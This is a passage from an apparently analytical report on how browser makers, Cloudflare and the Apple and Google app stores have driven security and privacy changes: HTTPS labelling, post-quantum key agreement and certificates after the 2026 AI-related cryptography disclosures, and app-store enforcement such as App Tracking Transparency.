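All these sites faced the same label in Chrome, so the label cannot by itself explain why Cloudflare's customers were more than three times as likely to have HTTPS as GoDaddy's. Price and convenience probably explain much of the difference, and the kind of customer each company attracts may explain some of it. DigitalOcean, which rents out bare servers and leaves encryption to the customer, still reached 51% HTTPS, presumably because its customers know how to set it up.

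Free tools alone did not seem to be enough for small sites. Sites whose server program worked with Let's Encrypt's automatic installer were hardly more likely to have HTTPS than sites whose program did not. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts switched all their customers to HTTPS, the share of less popular sites with HTTPS would rise from 40% to 69%. A host that does this is also a chokepoint actor, but it does the work for its customers instead of penalising them.

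Neither study covers the universal label of July 2018, and Google's series is too coarse to isolate its effect. Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) reports that over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was encrypted in February of that year, which implies growth of about 8 to 13 percentage points a year since 2015. The share then grew to at least 95%, by 10 to 14 points a year, depending on when in 2020 it reached that level. These rates could mean that the label didn't speed up adoption, or that it sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed as only the more reluctant sites remained.

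In 2017 Felt and colleagues predicted from the existing trend that desktop browsing would be mostly HTTPS within two years, and they were about right. But their prediction was for a web where unencrypted sites are labeled insecure, since several of them worked on Chrome and knew what Google was planning.

The plateau is better evidence that the label had little effect, at least on the sites that still used HTTP. The label stayed on every HTTP page after 2020, and the HTTPS share hardly moved. Before making the prompt the default, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many had given the switch no attention, although it was not especially hard for them.

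Nobody can now say precisely how much of the move to encryption was due to Chrome's label and how much to free certificates, because Google labelled the whole web at once, which left no unlabelled sites for comparison, and free certificates were spreading in the same years. It may also have taken both. Dark Reading's *Google Chrome To Flag Non-HTTPS Logins, Credit Card Info 'Not Secure'* put Chrome's share of users at about 54% in 2016. With the adoption model's example values, a site gains 100 by encrypting, and it would lose 108 by refusing if a browser with that share showed a label that deterred one visitor in ten. Encrypting is then worth 208 to the site, which is less than the original cost of 500 but just more than a reduced cost of 200. Without the label, encrypting is worth only 100, so even the reduced cost would be too high.

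Google also ran the search engine, restricted browser features and belonged to the consortium behind Let's Encrypt, so it is much easier to show that Google helped move the web to HTTPS than to show that its warnings did.

### IPv6 and DNSSEC

No single company or regulator could impose other internet upgrades in this way. IPv6 is the newer system of internet addresses, designed because the older one, IPv4, has too few. It works only if the website, the visitor's device and the networks between them all support it. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that less than a third of the requests that could have used either system went over IPv6. In India the share was over two thirds, so adoption can go much further where local conditions favour it.

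A browser maker could put a warning on IPv4 sites, but many visitors could do nothing about it, because their internet provider may not offer IPv6. A large website that switched off IPv4 would lose those visitors to its competitors. Staying with IPv4 is also fairly easy, since many devices can share one address. No company both reaches all the parties and can penalize them for not switching without hurting itself.

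DNSSEC, which signs the internet's directory of names, splits the work in a similar way. The owner of a name has to sign it, and the network that looks it up has to check the signature. Even VeriSign, which ran the .com registry, could not make millions of owners sign. A network that rejected unsigned names would cut off its customers from those sites, and they would blame the network. Google could label HTTP pages because people could still open them, and because Let's Encrypt and the hosts had given most owners a cheap way to remove the label.

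### Objections from small and archival sites

For some owners, switching a site to HTTPS would take a lot of work. In Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), the owner of a blog with decades of archives explains why he hasn't switched. An encrypted page must also load its images and scripts over HTTPS, and an old page may load them from many other servers. He thinks the conversion could take up a year, and he doesn't want to spend his remaining years appeasing Google.

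Chrome does some of the work of moving sites to HTTPS. Since 2020 it has tried to fetch images on encrypted pages over HTTPS even where the page specifies HTTP, which helps only if the image's server supports HTTPS. An owner can also get a free certificate by putting a service such as Cloudflare in front of an old site, although this makes the site depend on another large company.

His second complaint is that a historical archive contains nothing that requires encryption. The security argument against this is strong, because the attacker in the café can replace a harmless essay as easily as a bank's login page, harming a reader who cannot see the change. He makes a fairer point in Scripting News (2026), written in December after the prompt had appeared on a page from 2000. He concedes that Google's wording is "strictly true" but objects that it doesn't mention that the site itself is secure.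 The danger is in the connection, and a reader who doesn't know the difference may conclude that the author is dangerous.

He also expects Google to invent "another hoop" once he has complied with this demand. He has some reason to, because Google has repeatedly increased the pressure on HTTP sites since 2017, and certificates that last only 47 days will soon make automatic renewal almost unavoidable. His broader objection is that nobody owns the web, and that citizens can vote out a president but not Google. The option to click "Continue" makes Google's decision milder, but website owners still have no say in it.

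The prompt also favours busy sites over archives. Regular visitors keep renewing their permission, so they rarely see the prompt again. Someone who looks up an old essay once a year will see it every time, and if the author has died or lost interest, nobody may be left to install a certificate.

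## Post-quantum encryption and the AI cryptography disclosures of 2026

Most people who visit a website through Cloudflare now use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Browser makers and Cloudflare switched it on, and hardly any of the visitors or site owners chose it. Websites still prove their identity with older methods. Replacing those methods became more urgent in December 2026, after the US government disclosed that AI companies had told it about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The next day, Google gave certificate authorities just over three months to stop using one common type of key.

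### Secrecy and proof of identity

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the browser and the server agree on a secret key for encrypting the page, a step called key agreement. The server also signs part of the exchange to prove that it is the one named in its certificate.

Both jobs often rely on elliptic curves. Such a curve supplies points that a computer can add together, and a fixed starting point G. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the point aG, which is G added to itself a times. The server picks its own secret number b and sends bG. Each side multiplies the point it receives by its own number, so both get abG, which becomes their key.

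An eavesdropper sees aG and bG, but has to work out a or b to find the key. On P-256 and Curve25519, the two common 256-bit curves, the best published method takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to be practical. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the curves with problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer.

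Protecting secrecy was more urgent than preventing forgery, because someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. If a hospital needs a record to stay private for 20 years, and a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away, the old encryption is already too weak. A forged signature works only during a live connection, so a quantum computer built in 2040 couldn't be used to impersonate a bank in 2026. Google's *moving forward together* says that Chrome has dealt with the recording threat through post-quantum key agreement, and that impersonation remains to be solved.

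### A change that website owners didn't have to make

The main post-quantum method for key agreement is ML-KEM, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It builds on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Because ML-KEM is fairly new, browser makers combine it with the older Curve25519, an approach called hybrid key agreement. The two sides run both methods and mix the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both.

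A browser lists the encryption methods it supports in its first message, and the server picks one. If the server doesn't support the hybrid method, they use an older one and the page opens as usual. Browser makers could therefore add the hybrid method without warning anyone or breaking any site. Firefox has supported it since October 2024, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*.

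Cloudflare could do the same for a large part of the web because visitors to its customers' sites connect to its machines first. Those machines can then fetch the page from the customer's own server, called the origin server, over a second connection. About 24% of websites use Cloudflare, according to an estimate quoted in HeadTopics' *Cloudflare、耐量子暗号への完全移行を2027年に前倒し 政府勧告とAIによる暗号研究の進展受け*. Cloudflare upgraded the visitor's connection for all of them by changing its own machines. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* dates this to 2022 and puts the protected share of human traffic at over 65% in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that by December it was 73% of browser connections initiated by people.

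No penalty is needed here because the site's owner pays nothing and makes no decision. In the first section's adoption model, a browser maker needed one because the owner had to pay for the change.

Cloudflare's customers control the other half of the journey. Only 18% of origin servers support post-quantum encryption, and their traffic also crosses networks where someone can record it. If browsers that are 73% ready met servers that are 18% ready, and readiness on one side had nothing to do with readiness on the other, the protected share of connections would be

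0.73 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. This is also a rough estimate of how many visits to Cloudflare's customers have the new encryption all the way to the origin server. Without the assumption of independence, the share could be anything from zero to 18%. The estimate leaves out the many pages that Cloudflare serves from stored copies, for which it doesn't need to contact the origin server at all.

For the web as a whole, 13% would be much too low. Mozilla found post-quantum encryption on 52% of all the connections that Firefox opens. The 18% is a share of servers, and a few companies with up-to-date servers receive much of the traffic, just as the busiest sites had left SHA-1 long before the rest. Cloudflare's machines support post-quantum encryption, so the missing 27% in its measurement comes from visitors' browsers. Current copies of Firefox support it too, and Mozilla attributes the 48%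 of connections without it to web servers.

Cloudflare would cut off most of its own customers if it refused to connect to origin servers that aren't ready, which would give them a strong reason to leave. Making compliance easy is more promising. OpenSSL, the encryption library on many web servers, has offered the hybrid method by default since a version released in 2025, so many owners will get it when they or their hosting companies next upgrade. For equipment that can't be upgraded, Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes a workaround that routes that equipment's traffic through quantum-safe tunnels.

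### Why certificates take longer

A company can often update encryption centrally, but authentication depends on outside suppliers, old systems and users' devices. Cloudflare explained this in April 2026 and warned that the change could take years (The Quantum Insider, *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline*, 2026).

Partial adoption also does less good for certificates than for hybrid key agreement, which protects every connection that uses it, even if other sites never adopt it. As with SHA-1, a site with a post-quantum certificate remains vulnerable until browsers reject the older kind. Browsers can't do that yet because no publicly trusted CA issues post-quantum certificates.

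The new signatures are also large. Google says that one can be over 20 times the size of today's, and that a connection in Chrome often relies on more than five signatures and two public keys. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, a signature is 2,420 bytes and a public key is 1,312. These signatures and keys all have to be sent before the page can start to load.

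Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of the overhead by letting one signature cover a large batch of certificates. The CA uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of each certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing any certificate would change the root, so the CA needs to sign only the root.

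Browsers fetch the roots in the background, before they need them. A website sends its certificate together with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree, and the browser uses these to recompute the root and check that it matches the one it already has. A batch of about a million certificates has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is about a million, so the proof is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

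| Type of certificate | Signatures | Public keys | Proof | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 5 × 64 | 2 × 64 | None | 448 |
| ML-DSA | 5 × 2,420 | 2 × 1,312 | None | 14,724 |
| ML-DSA with a Merkle tree | 1 × 2,420 | 1 × 1,312 | 640 | 4,372 |

The total for plain ML-DSA matches the figure of about 15 KB in Tom's Hardware. The one signature left in the last row is the server's, which has to be new for each connection. A browser that hasn't fetched the latest roots needs a longer certificate that includes the CA's signature.

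In February, Google (2026) described a trial with Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backs up every Merkle Tree Certificate, so a fault doesn't cut anyone off. Let's Encrypt expects to have its own system ready around February 2027, according to OpenNET's *Let's Encrypt начнёт выдавать TLS-сертификаты на основе постквантовых алгоритмов* (2026).

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On Monday 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers in which unreleased versions of its Claude model studied lattice problems. Rumours had circulated since Friday. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of a new panel of 21 cryptographers, which led people to speculate about a breakthrough. Anthropic had given its results to several members of this panel two weeks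 earlier.

The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. These lattices consist of blocks of size n. When the number of blocks is fixed, the algorithm's running time grows as n^O(log n), which is much slower than exponential growth.

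In a simplified example, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work of an attack by 2²⁵⁶ if the attack takes 2ⁿ steps, but by only 2¹⁷ if it takes n^(log₂ n) steps. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. At that size, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The panel calls the new attack's scale "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

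The panel expects researchers to improve the attack and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers. Its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

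The panel still advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, as hybrid key agreement does, and building systems that let engineers quickly replace one method with another.

### The findings that nobody published

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for the US government's most sensitive networks, advised the operators of those networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The steps it asked operators to take included making an inventory of every public-key method in use, according to the Free Press Journal, and isolating and monitoring systems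 they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director confirmed the disclosures in a joint statement, but said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers noted that the agencies did not name the affected systems.

Many readers connected the warning with Anthropic's papers, published two days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant those papers, but noted that the NSA had spoken of several companies and had left the lattice standards unchanged. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, carried by Hindustan Times). The official is almost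 certainly right, because the agencies would be unlikely to hurry people towards lattice-based standards if they were worried about a weakness in lattices.

Cryptographers tried to infer what the companies had found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this on what the NSA recommended and what it would temporarily tolerate, such as larger curves and RSA, an older public-key method. But Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods the NSA told operators to remove is currently approved for their networks, so the list could be restating existing policy.

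Mozilla said that nobody had disclosed the discoveries to it, but that it understood classical cryptanalysis, which needs no quantum computer, had advanced substantially against at least one widely used public-key system. For planning purposes, its engineers now assume that a well-funded state could break such a system, which would endanger a few valuable targets. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

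Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the government's guidance in a joint statement, which Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* reproduces. They urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible, but the statement set no date and did not commit any of the eight companies to specific action.

### New deadlines from Cloudflare and Google

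On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. HeadTopics reports that the target covers all its products and internal systems, and that Cloudflare will issue Merkle Tree Certificates for free from early 2027. Its customers will therefore get new certificates for their visitors without much effort, but Cloudflare cannot upgrade the customers' origin servers.

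Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority (CA) keys that use P-256. Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on such a key. Google had already contacted the affected CAs.

Google's 2026 decision gave certificate authorities (CAs) 102 days, whereas the withdrawal of SHA-1 had taken more than two years. The deadline could be this short mostly because certificates now expire sooner. About 25% of current certificates depend on a P-256 CA key, but more than 99% of those will expire before the deadline, according to estimates in Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza de los certificados*. Fewer than one certificate in 400 will therefore need early replacement. Apple's 2020 decision to shorten certificate lifetimes, which most CAs had opposed, thus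 helped make Google's decision much easier to comply with.

Expiry helps only if the CAs change their keys quickly. If a CA uses a P-256 key to sign a 90-day certificate after 15 December, the certificate will still be valid when Chrome begins to reject it, so the site will have to renew early. Let's Encrypt avoids the problem because its own elliptic-curve keys already use the larger curve P-384. An informal check of 39 sites, described in Minfin's *Google Chrome будет предупреждать об опасных сайтах с марта 2027* (2026), found that eight, including those of Visa and Signal, depend on affected CAs.

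Google's choice of target fits Valsorda's reading. The NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, but Chrome will continue to accept Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates, which use 2,048-bit RSA keys. If Google had only wanted to apply the NSA's guidance, it would probably have acted against those keys too. Replacing P-256 with P-384 would also do little against a quantum computer, since Shor's algorithm breaks both. However, Google may have left 2,048-bit RSA alone because it is too common to withdraw in three months.

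Millions of websites also have their own P-256 keys. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Google's advice to replace these keys and adopt hybrid key agreement, but Chrome won't penalise owners who ignore the advice. Google started with CA keys, which are more valuable targets than website keys because an attacker who breaks one can forge certificates for almost any site instead of impersonating just one. There are also few enough CA keys for one company to contact everyone who holds them.

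Outside the web, nobody has comparable power. The US government can give its own agencies orders, but it has given them until the end of 2030 to change key agreement on their most important systems, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The deadlines are this long partly because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, which somebody has to update piece by piece.

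### Acting on secret evidence

The findings behind the NSA's warning are not public, so website owners cannot judge whether P-256 is weak, how much an attack would cost or whether three months is the right deadline. By contrast, anyone with a computer could check the SHA-1 collision of 2017, and Anthropic's lattice papers are public.

Secrecy is easy to justify here, because publishing a practical attack on a common curve would help attackers while much of the internet still depends on that curve. But secrecy also makes the apparent agreement among companies weaker evidence than it looks. Mozilla acted on the NSA's advice and on what it had heard. Some of the eight companies that endorsed the guidance may have made the discoveries themselves, and others may know only what the government told them. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said after receiving private information that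 the matter was significant. His statement is some evidence, though he couldn't show anyone the basis for it.

Acting before the evidence is public is still reasonable here, because a mistake would do little harm. Browser makers and CAs had planned to replace these keys anyway, and most websites will get a new certificate through automatic renewal. Better public evidence would be needed to justify demanding expensive new equipment. Banks, public agencies and large companies that install certificates by hand have the most work to do. They have until 15 March to find and replace the affected certificates, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old keys.

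## Security and privacy rules in the app stores

Apple and Google can keep an app off most phones by refusing to publish it, which gives them more power over app developers than a browser maker has over websites. They have used this power with mixed success. Google got developers to fix more than a million apps, but its checks also missed flaws it had promised to block. Apple said apps would have to encrypt their connections by the end of 2016, then postponed the rule without setting a new date. In 2021 it made apps ask permission before tracking people, and competition authorities later fined it for how it did this.

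### How a store enforces a rule

A developer has to send every new app and every update to the store, which checks it before anyone can install it. Software scans the code for known flaws, and reviewers make judgments such as whether a developer has a good reason for an exception. A store that finds a problem can reject the app, set a deadline for fixing it, block further updates or remove the app. Blocking updates does the developer little harm at first, because people can still install the old version, but the app gradually falls behind its competitors.

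Apple and Google make the operating systems as well as the stores, so they can also enforce a rule by having iOS or Android block the prohibited action. This can stop every app that attempts it, whereas review works only if the company notices a violation.

Users can do little to enforce such rules themselves. Chrome could put its warning next to the address of an unencrypted page, but apps have no address bar, as the digital rights group EFF notes in *Closing the Gap in Encryption on Mobile*. People who use an app can't see where it sends their data or whether the data is encrypted.

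### Google's list of known flaws

Google began its App Security Improvement programme in 2014. Google scans every app before accepting it into its store, Google Play, and keeps scanning the apps already there. If it finds one of the flaws it checks for, it sends the developer instructions and usually a deadline. For some flaws, it then blocks all updates to the app until the developer fixes the problem.

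*Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* (Technology Decisions) gave an early count of more than 90,000 developers who had made changes. By February 2019, the totals had reached 300,000 developers and a million apps, according to *Android Security Improvement update* (Mutchler and Kelly, 2019). Developers fixed over 75,000 of those apps in 2018. These figures come from Google and don't include the number of apps it flagged, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of developers complied.

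Complying often took developers little work. Of the 26 flaws for which Google set a deadline, 14 were in named libraries (ready-made code that many apps share), and seven of those libraries were for showing ads. A developer could usually fix such a flaw by installing a newer version of the library. In July 2026, Google's page listing the flaws still gave the total as over a million apps, and its newest entry dated from February 2022.

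The programme was much less reliable at keeping flawed apps out. By default, Android checks a server's certificate much as a browser does, but developers can replace the check with their own code, and some of that code accepts any certificate, even an attacker's. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would block apps with any of three kinds of faulty check.

To test this, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, submitted 18 deliberately flawed apps.

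| Flaw in the test app | Apps submitted | Apps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts invalid certificates | 8 | 0 |
| Accepts a certificate for the wrong server | 4 | 0 |
| Ignores certificate errors on web pages inside the app | 3 | 1 |
| Contains a library with a faulty check | 3 | 1 |

Google Play caught the simplest version of the web-page flaw but missed it when the researchers put the same code behind a debugging switch. The library it blocked was an old version of Acra, which sends crash reports to developers. Acra's faulty code never ran in the test app, yet Google Play let through several apps that did accept any certificate.

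Oltrogge and colleagues withdrew the accepted apps at once, so the test does not show whether a later scan would have caught them. But they also analysed 15,000 apps from the store and found faulty certificate checks in 5,511 (36.7%). Their tool couldn't tell whether the faulty code ever runs, so the share of unsafe apps was probably lower. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) found that the problem persisted in popular apps. Some of these apps replaced Android's check with a faulty one for every connection they made.

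The programme thus worked well for developers who were willing to fix their apps when given clear instructions. But a developer who never gets the alert has no reason to change anything, however severe the penalty for ignoring it.

### Apple's postponed deadline

iOS has included a feature called App Transport Security since 2015. It blocks connections that don't use HTTPS with up-to-date settings. It is on by default, but a developer can switch it off, for one server or for all of them, in the app's settings file.

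In 2016 Apple announced that by the end of the year its reviewers would require "reasonable justification" for many of these exceptions. Apple's *App Transport Security* makes clear that this was a change in review policy and that the operating system would still allow the exceptions.

Developers weren't ready. Loeb (2016) reported for IBM that shortly before the deadline, the security firm Appthority examined the 200 most common iOS apps on company devices and found that 97% used an exception or some other weaker setting. Engadget (2016) reported that Google had published code that let developers bypass the protection. On 21 December Apple extended the deadline and said it would announce a new date later. Its developer support page still had no new date in August 2019.

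By then the security company Wandera had analysed more than 30,000 iOS apps that employees commonly use. BetaNews' *iOS app developers take shortcuts on security* (2019) reports that 67.8% of them switched the protection off completely. These apps may still encrypt everything they send, but iOS no longer forces them to.

Advertising was probably the main reason developers turned the protection off, according to Help Net Security's *Two-thirds of iOS apps don't use App Transport Security*. A free app may show ads from dozens of companies, and if one of them still uses HTTP, the protection blocks its ads and the developer loses money. Wandera's figures fit this explanation, since the protection was fully on in 45.7% of paid apps but in at most 32.2% of all the apps.

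Apple's *Preventing Insecure Network Connections* lists five exceptions that developers now have to justify. One acceptable reason is that the app must connect to someone else's server that doesn't support secure connections. That describes the difficulty with ads fairly well, so the rule probably changes little for the apps that caused the problem.

Developers could mostly comply with Google's programme by changing code in their own apps. Apple's rule was harder to comply with because it depended on other companies' servers, and Apple would have had to reject a large share of the store's apps to enforce it strictly. Apple had more success where it could act without the developers. In 2017 its operating systems stopped trusting certificates signed with SHA-1, apart from some that companies use internally.

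### What developers did with Android's secure default

Google tried a different approach on Android. From version 9, released in August 2018, Android disallowed unencrypted connections by default, though developers could explicitly allow them. The default applied only to apps built for Android 9 or later, so Google Play began requiring new apps to be built for those versions in August 2019, and updates that November. The store only had to check which version an app was built for, without inspecting its encryption.

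For *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (2020), Possemato and Fratantonio downloaded 125,419 popular apps in the summer of 2019, before the second deadline. Only 16,332 of them had their own network security settings, and 84.8% of those allowed unencrypted traffic, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as more than 97%. In spring 2020 they downloaded the 108,542 apps that were still available.

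| Unencrypted connections in spring 2020 | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 35,789 | 33% |
| Allowed, because the app was built for an older Android | 42,353 | 39% |
| Allowed, because the developer chose to | 30,400 | 28% |

The largest group consists of developers who had done nothing. A rule for updates doesn't reach an app that nobody updates.

Only 65,722 of the apps were built for Android 9 or later, which blocks unencrypted traffic by default. If nearly all of the apps that blocked this traffic were among them, developers kept the default in about 54% of these 65,722 apps and overrode it in 46%.

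Oltrogge and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 565,910 free apps built for Android 9 or later. Of these, 84,060 allowed unencrypted traffic through a settings file and 174,369 through an older, simpler switch. If the two groups don't overlap, 258,429 apps, again 46%, overrode the default.

The 46% is a better measure of how developers respond to a secure default than the 88.87% that Oltrogge and colleagues emphasise. The 88.87% is the share of custom settings files that weakened Android's default security, and only about 7% of the apps they collected (99,212 of 1,335,322) had such a file. Most developers who write one do so because they want an exception.

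Trend Micro's *Mobile Security* cites Google's figure that 80% of Android apps encrypt traffic by default, up from none at the start of 2018. That is well above even the 54%, so Google was probably counting different apps or using a looser definition.

Many developers weakened the default because they were following instructions. Possemato and Fratantonio traced common settings to programming forums and to the instructions for advertising libraries. Developers using one such library, MoPub, were instructed to allow unencrypted traffic everywhere except to example.com, an address reserved for use in examples. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps that contained these settings, including the pointless exception.

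Some of the exceptions were unnecessary. In 8,935 apps, the developer had allowed HTTP to a server that also supported HTTPS. Other exceptions put users' data at risk. Oltrogge and colleagues ran 20 random apps that had allowed unencrypted traffic, and 13 of them sent user data unencrypted. They then picked 20 apps that seemed likely to handle sensitive data, and 11 of those sent login details unencrypted.

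Possemato and Fratantonio proposed letting a developer relax the encryption rule for one library instead of the whole app. An ad could still arrive over HTTP while the app's own login stayed encrypted. This would make compliance easier without requiring every advertising company to upgrade first.

### App Tracking Transparency

Apple's best-known privacy rule combined a block in the operating system with a promise developers had to keep. Each iPhone has a random number called the Identifier for Advertisers, which any app could once read unless the user had found the setting to turn it off. If a game and a dating app both sent this number to the same data broker, the broker could tell that the same person used both.

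Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user says no, iOS withholds the device's advertising identifier from the app. Apple's store rules also forbid the app to identify the user in other ways, but iOS can't enforce this rule automatically.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared 1,759 apps from the UK App Store before and after the change. They ran each version for 30 seconds on a real iPhone and recorded what it sent. The phone for the newer versions was set to refuse all tracking. (Some apps failed to run, which left 1,685 for the analysis.)

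| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The block worked perfectly in this test. Its effect in practice depends on how many people refuse tracking, and early surveys put that share at 60% to 95%. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) reports a study in which 91% of Android users were trackable, compared with 17% of Apple users.

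App makers also tried to get more people to grant permission. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) cites a study by Mohamed and colleagues in which 59% of apps used manipulative designs around the permission prompt.

The store's ban on other methods was weaker. Fingerprinting can narrow down who owns a phone by combining details such as its model, language, mobile network and software version. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that used it to obtain a shared identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng calculated the identifier on its own servers, where Apple's reviewers couldn't inspect the process.

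The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they looked again in February, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had added a layer of encryption that hid what they were sending. A small test on a newer version of iOS found no sign of the practice, so Apple may have stopped it in that version.

This is displacement within the same phone. Smaller data brokers lost the identifier they relied on, while companies such as Google and Facebook could still recognise many people by their sign-ins. Kollnig and colleagues also cite reports that advertisers moved spending from iPhones to Android.

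App makers in the EU and the UK already needed consent for most such tracking, but many had ignored the law for years. Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that one company's changes seemed to have done more than years of work by regulators. iOS withheld the identifier from all companies on the same terms, whereas a regulator has to investigate them one at a time.

### The competition cases

Apple's own advertising largely fell outside its definition of tracking, which covers data that a company combines with data from other companies. Apple can learn a great deal from its own store and devices. Kollnig and colleagues saw iPhones send Apple a serial number and other permanent identifiers that no other company's apps could read. Apple told them that it aimed ads only at groups of at least 5,000 people.

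On 31 March 2025 the French competition authority announced a €150 million fine against Apple. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, between April 2021 and July 2023 Apple abused its dominant position in distributing apps for iPhones and iPads. The authority did not fundamentally object to the aim of protecting privacy, but it found the way Apple pursued that aim neither necessary nor proportionate.

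The rules led to several consent pop-ups in other companies' apps, and the way these interacted wasn't neutral. The Autorité de la concurrence said that smaller publishers suffered most, because they depend on data collected by others while the largest platforms have their own. The Autorité's fine was the first by any competition authority over App Tracking Transparency, according to Loeve and Foo at Reuters. Italy's authority imposed a fine of about €98 million in December 2025, also objecting that developers had to ask for consent twice.

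Apple said it was disappointed by the French decision, according to AFP's *France fines Apple 150 million euros* (2025). The company maintained that the prompt was the same for all developers, including itself, and pointed out that the authority hadn't ordered any specific changes. Apple appealed. According to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, an online record of the case, the Paris Court of Appeal refused in April 2026 to exclude the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, and had not yet ruled on the fine.

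Apple's argument about the prompt doesn't address the main complaint, because an identical prompt affects companies unequally if one of them rarely needs to show it. The prompt still protected users, and under the French authority's reasoning, Apple could keep that protection if it removed the extra burden on its competitors.

### Apps from outside the store and AI-generated sexual images

Google Play's rules apply only to apps in the store, but Android users can also install apps from elsewhere. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones, which include nearly all those sold outside China, would eventually accept apps only from developers who had proved their identity to Google. It planned to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google argued that scammers whose apps it removed could too easily return under another name, and said it had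 found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in those on Google Play.

Critics said the requirement would extend Google's control to competing stores. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, said it would end the project in its current form, because F-Droid can't make volunteer developers register with Google. In November 2025 Google responded that it would still let experienced users install unverified apps after a series of warnings. The requirement makes it harder to avoid Google's rules by going outside its store, but it covers only the developer's identity and wouldn't prevent a verified developer from releasing careless code.

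The stores' willingness to enforce their rules came into question in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children. On 9 January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps until the problem was solved. Both companies had rules that seemed to cover the case, but they kept the apps in their stores that month while X restricted the feature.

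Later in January the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported that it had found dozens of apps in each store that could digitally undress people in photographs. Apple and Google then removed or suspended many of them. Both companies could have found these apps by searching their own stores, as the watchdog had. Removing a little-known app has almost no consequences for a store, whereas removing X would have angered millions of users and its owner, one of the world's most powerful businessmen.

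## Two unilateral decisions that were withdrawn: Chrome's cookie ban and Apple's photo scanning

In January 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies, a common tracking tool, from Chrome. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse. Both companies later dropped their plans. Each could have made its change with a software update, so these cases test the willingness condition.

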